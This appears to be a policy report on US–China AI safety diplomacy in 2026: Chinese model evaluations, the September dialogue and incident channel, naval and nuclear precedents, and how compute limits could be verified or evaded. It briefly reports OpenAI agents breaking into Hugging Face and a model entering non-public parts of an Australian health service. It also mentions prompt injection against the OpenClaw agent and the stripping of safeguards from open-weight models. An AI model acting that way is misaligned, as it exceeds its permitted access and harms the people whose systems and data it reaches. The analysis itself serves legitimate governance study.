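Newer Chinese models have a more mixed record. CAISI found in 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to hijack or trick than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. That improvement helps an honest company that uses the model as an agent, but does little against a determined attacker, who can run the model privately and remove the safeguards.

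Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with cyberattacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into and take over. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own if someone gave it a way into the network. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the results do not show how often the public versions of the American models would have refused.

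Moonshot responded by removing cyberattack material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Removing such material protects an open-weight model more durably than teaching it to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just removing a refusal. It also made the model less appealing to customers who defend computer networks, since they want the same skills.

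But The Next Web notes that K3 had scored only 33 percent, so Moonshot still released a much more capable hacking tool than before. The company was willing to make its model somewhat safer but not to withhold the weights.

### What does Beijing want from other countries?

In July 2026, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). He called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and said countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". But he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", as Thorbecke reports. With both phrases, he was criticizing the American practice of citing national security to justify blacklists and chip controls.

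At the same conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it had proposed there a year earlier. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the original proposal vague. TC260 now describes WAICO as an authoritative and open platform, and wants countries to use such platforms to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. According to Xiao, some people in Washington see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

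Beijing also supports two United Nations initiatives on AI. China Focus notes that at the Security Council in September 2025, Beijing endorsed international oversight of AI while the United States rejected it. A UN process suits China because the United States can't decide alone who takes part. It also appeals to developing countries that have no frontier models but want a say in the rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to set the rules for AI as well as catch up in building it.

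Beijing does not accept that AI development should slow down. On 14 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun sharply criticised Amodei's essay on AI safety, which presented the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarian states (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Lee reports that the ministry dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

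TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day. The two statements can be reconciled, since a government can believe that AI might escape control and still reject a plan from an American executive who wants to keep chip controls in place and China behind. Under Amodei's plan, China would have had to accept second place along with the safety rules.

Chinese scholars have been more specific than their government. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that Beijing has let Washington shape much of the agenda for the talks and has not publicly set out a clear one of its own. She would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could name kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations. She also proposes a joint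 working group on testing, and emergency contacts in the relevant agencies because an accident could otherwise look like an attack, a risk she had already warned about in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026).

Her conditions are modest. She asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, but she doesn't ask them to lift existing ones. She also wants scientists to be able to attend without risking trouble when they travel later. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the governments to agree which departments are responsible and which incidents they must report, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

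These scholars do not speak for the government. China Focus points out, however, that Chinese research institutions on AI governance are closer to the state than Western ones, which gives them more influence at home and makes foreigners less sure of their independence. The scholars' proposals are probably a fair guide to what Beijing would tolerate but a weaker guide to which agreements it would sign.

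### Does Beijing fear AI or use the fear?

One explanation of China's behaviour is that its leaders fear some AI dangers for their own reasons. In Thorbecke's view, officials obsessed with control have little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Party's grip on power. If this is right, one would expect Beijing to warn its own citizens as well as foreigners, restrain its companies even when doing so hurts China in other ways, and cooperate without demanding concessions in return.

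The rival explanation is that Beijing talks about safety to gain influence over the world's AI rules and to weaken export controls. If so, we would expect Beijing to put its effort into speeches and new organisations, ask for chips or sanctions relief in return for cooperation, and leave its companies largely alone at home.

Some of Beijing's conduct at home fits the first explanation. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned users of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak their data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using OpenClaw safely, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which became a popular topic on Chinese social media, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These warnings were for Chinese users, so a wish to impress foreign diplomats does not explain them.

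However, they concerned leaks and misinformation rather than AI that nobody could stop. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank did consider loss of control over very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The government wants more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It would be unlikely to set such targets if it expected agents to escape control soon. The 2026 framework suggests that official concern has since grown, but the targets remain.

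WAICO and the complaint about export controls in TC260's list of safety risks fit the second explanation better. So does Beijing's tendency to be most ambitious about rules where it has many allies. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a decade-long contest over who sets global AI rules and whose technology developing countries use. She thinks this contest helps explain China's tighter regulation and its willingness to slow some model releases, which could otherwise look like evidence of fear.

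The evidence on chips fits the second explanation less well. Schaefer also notes Beijing's hard line against importing Nvidia's chips, which is odd for a government trying to trade safety promises for them. Beijing could still want better chips or the machines to make them. But it agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026 without any loosening of the controls. Neither required much of Beijing, so this shows only that it will cooperate without getting anything in return when it has little to give up.

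China may want to limit exports of its AI models for safety, to protect its technology, or both. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry consulted companies about restricting foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreigners could still have used the models as an online service. This would make misuse easier to monitor, but it would also protect Chinese technology, and the ministry discussed limits on sending training data abroad at the same time. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell which motive mattered more. By late October China had new AI export controls. Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights days later.

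The evidence suggests that China is motivated by both concern about AI's dangers and a desire for influence. Beijing seems to fear political disorder most, then cyberattacks and misbehaving AI agents, and only then a general loss of control. It also suspects that Washington wants influence. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. So a Chinese official who takes the dangers seriously could still refuse an American proposal because of who would benefit from it.

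Given these motives, China is most likely to accept arrangements against terrorists and criminals, warnings about accidents, and exchanges on how to test models and agents. Persuading it to limit the pace of development would be much harder, because that would conflict with its adoption targets and might preserve the American lead. Military limits may be harder still. The Chinese armed forces made what they call "intelligentization" a formal goal in 2019, and Lee finds little sign of arguments for restraint in their published doctrine.

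## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel. According to Bessent, their presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits what a company may build.

### The first attempt, 2023 to 2024

The two governments first endorsed a common warning about frontier AI in November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Together with 26 other countries and the European Union, they declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep studying the risks but made no enforceable commitments. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their officials would discuss AI.

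Those officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on something specific that AI should not do. But the statement covers only the final decision. An AI system used to analyse radar and satellite data could still produce a false warning of incoming missiles, and a president would then decide whether to launch based on that error.

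The United States had already adopted a broader rule for itself in 2022, requiring human involvement in every step critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. About 60 countries endorsed similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul two months before the Lima meeting, but China did not. The narrower Lima wording may have been the most Beijing would accept.

The two governments had not held a second round of talks by the time Biden left office in January 2025. The next month, China signed the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but the Trump administration refused to. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce when they met in South Korea that October, but they made no agreement on AI safety.

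### How did the talks resume?

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to go there in almost nine years. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. But specialists in DigiChina's forum on the summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, considered the promise of its new channels uncertain.

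Substantive talks came four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue was now in place and that the two sides might meet again in two months.

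The Chinese side was more reserved. Stanciuc reports that Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which gives the official Chinese account, describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on trade and the economy and does not mention Bessent's proposal.

Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

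Diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks, whereas the officials who handle tariffs lead the 2026 talks. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, so they can get a decision quickly. But they also have to negotiate over farm exports and rare earths, which leaves less time for AI safety, and a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks as well as the trade talks.

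### How do the two texts of September compare?

Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that, before the main meeting, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported the same day that Xi had urged safeguards on AI at the White House, which does not fit well with Trump's account of China's position.

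The two governments published their AI agreement separately, after their leaders had finished meeting. The White House released its version late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its version on Saturday, as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Each version has three sentences on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

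| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

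The sentences are so alike that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York meeting as the first. A government can more easily deny an understanding that only the other side has published, but both published this one, so neither can plausibly deny having agreed to this dialogue and this channel.

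The two governments used different terms for the technology. The White House said both leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing wrote "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in everyday diplomacy, since each side knows what the other means. It could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement, because a duty to report incidents involving superintelligence, as researchers use the term, would not yet cover any system.

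According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but it may be more useful if an AI system contributes to a clash at sea or in the air, because military officers would learn of the clash first.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent endorsed sharing testing practices and said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue had listed neither subject. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, but Xi still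 met Trump.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a rule for the military use of AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote two versions of it from that interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI should not act alone in "major military actions".

These versions differ greatly. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. The first version would forbid that, while the second would allow it, along with drones that choose their own targets in a small engagement. Bessent repeated the second version later in the interview, when he said that no major operation should begin without a human. Governments already start major operations by human decision, so this version would constrain neither of them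 much at present. It might constrain them more later, if AI made it possible to fight faster than commanders can follow.

The Chinese account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is a call for action, not a record of an agreement, and it concerns AI in general. Xinhua did not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

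This silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because Chinese officials choose what to publish. They published more than one version of the meeting. The longer one, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a request from Trump for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", which the shorter one omits. Still, Beijing published its own text of the September agreement within a day and has not done the same for the military understanding. Until it does, that understanding is an oral agreement that one side has reported in two different forms.

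The two translations also differ on whether Xi warns of "safety risks" or "security risks", because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. This ambiguity could matter for the incident channel. An American official who hears "AI safety incident" may think of a model that escapes its developers' control, while a Chinese official may also think of a fake video that causes political unrest.

### What would happen in an AI emergency?

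The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, a threshold based on harm, but in November he spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models, which makes the threshold depend on who built the system.

Two recent incidents show how much this leaves open. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In June, one of OpenAI's models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Neither case involved a Chinese victim, so Washington could reasonably say that neither concerned Beijing. Beijing could reasonably reply that it would want to know when American agents get out of control.

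Open-weight models raise another difficulty. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might learn of it from the news. The channel is therefore better suited to accidents inside a company or government than to misuse by outsiders, although both governments find misuse the easiest danger to discuss.

A government can pass on a warning only if the company involved tells it in time. Lim and Kok describe the absence of private companies as a key gap in the plan. Stanciuc notes that, before the New York talks, Nikkei reported that the American side would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The published September texts contain no such request.

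Public statements also did not identify the channel's staff or explain what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Earlier communication lines between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

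A badly run channel could be worse than none. Suppose an AI agent operating from China damages an American power grid, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe Beijing would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents, and would send a false one to disguise 20 percent of attacks. They should then raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 80 percent if a warning arrives, and lower it to 20 percent if none does. But if no warning arrived only because nobody in Beijing was on duty, the channel would have made an accident look like an attack.

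In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about the same confusion. He argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually settled such questions for nuclear weapons. They opened their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. AI has no equally obvious event that would require notice, so officials would probably have to agree on a list of examples.

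It is also unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for one. Either government could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. But the presidents also discussed trade, Taiwan and fentanyl, so they could not have compared testing methods in any detail.

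### Does any of this bind anyone?

The agreements commit the governments to talk and to warn, and most of them would be hard to check from outside.

| Agreement | Does it bind anyone? | Could outsiders check it? | Does it change what an AI company does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | No | Not directly |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Politically but not legally | No | No |
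| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Only to meet | Yes, if the governments announce the meetings | Not yet |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | To set it up, with no published duty to use it | They could confirm that it exists but would rarely notice a withheld warning | Not yet |
| Military crisis memorandum, promised in September 2026 | Not until the militaries conclude it | Partly | No |
| Military use of AI, November 2026 | Politically, if Bessent's account is right | No | No |

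Two of these could eventually affect companies. If the dialogue produced better tests for dangerous abilities, the government centres that test models could start using them. The incident channel could lead each government to require its developers to report serious accidents quickly, because the government would otherwise have nothing to pass on. By contrast, the chip rules of 16 November, which Washington adopted alone, bind companies by law and can stop a Chinese developer from renting the computing power it needs.

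### Are the agreements only symbolic?

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from Trump, who has said that he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He is therefore unlikely to let the dialogue lead to rules. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the competition would change little because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. He thinks the channel is easy to set up but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively.

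Supporters value the agreements for the contacts they create. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthrough in Washington. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have never spoken to each other will find it harder to judge whether a warning is honest.

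Supporters disagree about how much trust this requires. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the channel can start without it, because both countries know they are vulnerable. Sun's argument is stronger for simple warnings, which require little of the sender. Chen's view fits the harder subjects he hopes later meetings will cover, such as distillation and AI weapons.

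The sceptics are right that nothing agreed so far slows the race, but the channel was never meant to. It should be judged by whether it prevents a misunderstanding, and for that purpose the missing details do more harm than Trump's remarks. Officials could settle most of these details without a new decision by either president, by naming an office on each side, agreeing on examples of reportable incidents and rehearsing an alert. Kyle Chan suggests a similarly modest start for the dialogue, with exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

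Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Lawder and Chiacu report that decisions on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will probably wait until that meeting, and they don't mention AI as a topic for it. In September the leaders extended the truce by two months, from 10 November to about 10 January. If the truce lapses, Bessent and He will have to manage a trade dispute and the AI talks at the same time.

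## What could rivals agree to, and could they check it?

The United States and China can cooperate on some safety work without trusting each other. If both allowed inspections, they could probably also check that the other was keeping to a limit on the largest training runs. Smaller runs are much harder to police, because the chips for them fit in an ordinary-looking building.

### What can they do without trust?

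Under safety in parallel, each country makes its own AI safer and the two exchange information. This requires little trust because neither relies on the other's promises. Sheehan writes that the Americans can't just believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger "very seriously", but a detailed discussion often shows whether they have thought hard about it and worked on safeguards. A government can understand a risk well and still decide to take it, so Sheehan would combine these impressions with an analysis of China's interests.

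His test for what to share is whether a technique does far more for safety than for capability. In his example, a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The safety gain matters because an accident in China could harm Americans, while a 2 percent gain in capability would barely affect the race. The figures are only an illustration, and officials would struggle to measure either one. The test is most useful for ruling out techniques that mainly make a model more capable.

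Sheehan also warns against trading looser US chip controls for more Chinese work on safety. Safety work never ends, and he expects a government that does it only as a concession to do it badly. If looser controls are all Chinese officials want from the talks, he thinks the Americans should walk away. His warning is strongest for work that outsiders can't see, such as careful testing. It is weaker for a limit that inspectors can check, because a government that stays under the limit has kept its promise, whatever its motives.

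Some cooperation doesn't need governments. Xiao notes that an open-source model from China's Z.AI helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For the official talks, she thinks the least sensitive subjects may be protecting children and AI's effects on jobs and education. Agreement on these would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but it would give officials practice working together.

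### Which safety research can they share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) judges four areas of research by the risks of rivals working on them together. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

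| Area | Main danger of sharing it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Engineers learn about the other side's hardware or plant a backdoor in the checking system | Less challenging |
| Protocols, such as common safety procedures | A country steers the standards to its own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | A country uses the shared computing power to build something harmful | More challenging |
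| Evaluations, or tests of what models can do | The tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms a claim the other side has already made. For instance, a method for proving how much computation went into a training run doesn't help anyone train a better model. Protocols are also suitable, since they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

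Some safety research fails these tests. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. It makes models safer but also improves their performance, so it might fail Sheehan's test too.

Bucknall and colleagues ranked the four areas by how safe the research is to share and did not compare their benefits. The governments have shown most interest in model testing, one of the harder areas. Bessent has endorsed exchanging good practice in it, and Sheehan considers methods of testing for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could share. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 lacks a common definition of an AI incident. Cooperating on a definition would be easier than cooperating on testing, since it is a protocol.

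Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author.

### How can a test for a danger help someone create it?

To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the methods they discover can work just as well for someone else who wants that performance. Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. If a tester found a similar trick for designing pathogens, explaining the test would reveal the trick.

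A test for a dangerous capability can also help a developer train a model to have it. A government that wanted a model for cyberattacks could try several training methods and keep whichever raised the score most. If a computer can mark the test, the developer could even use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. A realistic test may also contain secrets, because testing whether a model could shut down a power grid requires knowing where the grid is weak.

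The two countries can avoid much of this by sharing the software that runs tests but not the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has published such software, called Inspect. The two countries can also study problems that affect all tests, such as questions that leak into a model's training data. Early experiments suggest that a developer could run another country's secret questions on its model without seeing them. If even that seems too risky, Sheehan proposes that the officials discuss their general approach to testing instead.

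### What made the 1972 naval agreement work?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, sometimes damaging ships or killing people. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for such encounters and gave the navies a way to settle complaints. Incidents then became far fewer and less severe, according to a book review published by Air University, a US Air Force college.

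Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons the Soviet Union wanted the agreement. Both sides feared that an incident could escalate. The Soviet navy had begun to carry out the same kinds of surveillance as the American navy, so the rules would protect its ships too. Relations between the two countries were also improving.

Relations soon got worse again, but the navies kept meeting once a year to review the latest incidents. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how close they came to stopping. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days against one ship, the USS Harlan County. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was where the Americans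 could seek redress for violations, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow. In 1983 the navy secretary said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed some of their own procedures after Soviet complaints.

The agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not prevent Soviet ships from ramming two American warships near Crimea in 1988. *Beyond Competition*, a Chinese study published by the Wilson Center, argues that the agreement changed the form of the two countries' competition without reducing the tension between them. That is a fair description, but the new form involved fewer collisions, which is what the navies wanted.

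The United States and China tried to copy the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their 1998 agreement on maritime safety adopted many of its provisions, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but Redden and Saunders note that it left out the detailed rules for ships and aircraft. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. Redden and Saunders doubt that better rules would have helped, because other rules already covered such encounters and China was taking risks on purpose to discourage American surveillance near its coast. Brookings (2020) judged that after three decades of effort, the two countries' crisis mechanisms were still of little use and that officials rarely used them even in real crises.

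Some of the conditions that helped the US and the Soviet Union agree on rules for naval encounters in 1972 also apply to AI. The US and China both fear an accident that escalates, and both run frontier models, so the same rules would protect both. Neither gains anything from an AI agent that escapes its developers' control, which makes accidents a better subject for rules than surveillance was in 2001, when a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Rules about cyberattacks would face the same problem as the 1998 US–China agreement on military maritime safety, because governments order cyberattacks deliberately.

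The main difference is that AI accidents are harder for a rival to observe. When two ships nearly collide, both crews know it, but a government may never hear about an accident in the other country's data centre. A yearly review of AI incidents could therefore cover only the cases that both sides know about or choose to disclose. The review would still be worth copying, especially the habit of meeting even in years when relations are bad. CNAS (2024) proposed a more direct extension, which would apply the US–China rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft and add a signal that their operators had lost control. The other side's crew could see such a signal, so it would work as the old rules did.

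### Do the nuclear precedents fit?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

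AI has the first of these features, but only sometimes the second. A way to protect a model's weights from theft can be separate from the model, as a lock is separate from a bomb and doesn't make it more powerful. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful.

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for checking compliance with a limit. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to verify them. It also uses remote cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. The system works because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and leave traces where people handle them.

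Advanced chips are also hard to produce, and inspectors can count them. But chips leave no radioactive dust, and the same chip can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it onto a few disks and return the chips to ordinary work, so an inspector who arrives late may find nothing wrong.

The politics differ too, because the IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would put the two leading powers themselves under inspection. A closer precedent is the US–Soviet missile treaties of the late Cold War, under which each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. The two rivals also tested verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

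### How large a training run could a country hide?

The size of a training run determines how many chips a cheater has to hide. If a run takes *F* operations and lasts *T* seconds, and each chip does *r* useful operations per second, the number of chips is

*N* = *F* / (*r* × *T*).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need about 29,000 chips if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts. A run ten times as large would need ten times as many chips and ten times the power to finish in the same time.

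| Operations in the run | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |

The smaller runs are much easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to conceal them. These sites need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a study in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

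By this measure, satellites would probably find an unconcealed site for the 10²⁶ run and miss one for the 10²⁵ run. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. In the example, 1,200 chips drawing 1.6 megawatts could do that in 100 days.

A government trying to conceal its site could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even 100,000 chips could run on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions, and that inspectors would have their best chance of detecting the site during construction. A mine would suit a cheater better than the seabed, because builders could pass the work off as ordinary mining and engineers could still reach the chips for repairs. The 290,000 chips in the largest run would be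 much harder to hide, if only because they need as much electricity as a city.

A cheater could also train more slowly at a smaller site. Over 300 days, the 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs fewer than 10,000 chips and about 14 megawatts. But inspectors would have three times as long to find the site, and the model might no longer be at the frontier by the time it was finished.

### How would inspectors check?

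*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare and that nobody is secretly using other chips. The paper proposes six "layers of verification", each of which might eventually expose a violation on its own.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
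|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work | The supplier may have tampered with the chip |
| Network taps | A device intercepts the data passing between chips | Its strongest form needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked | Analysts need a computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a secret project | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
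| Interviews | Staff contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal a project | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The six layers of verification are not fully independent, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent. China could probably keep such a project secret more easily than the United States could, so American negotiators have more reason to insist on the technical layers.

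New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors at a few factories could record most chips as they leave, but the inspectors would also need access to China's own chipmakers.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, but that around a million chips would still be missing. If these matched the chips in the example, they could do more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time.

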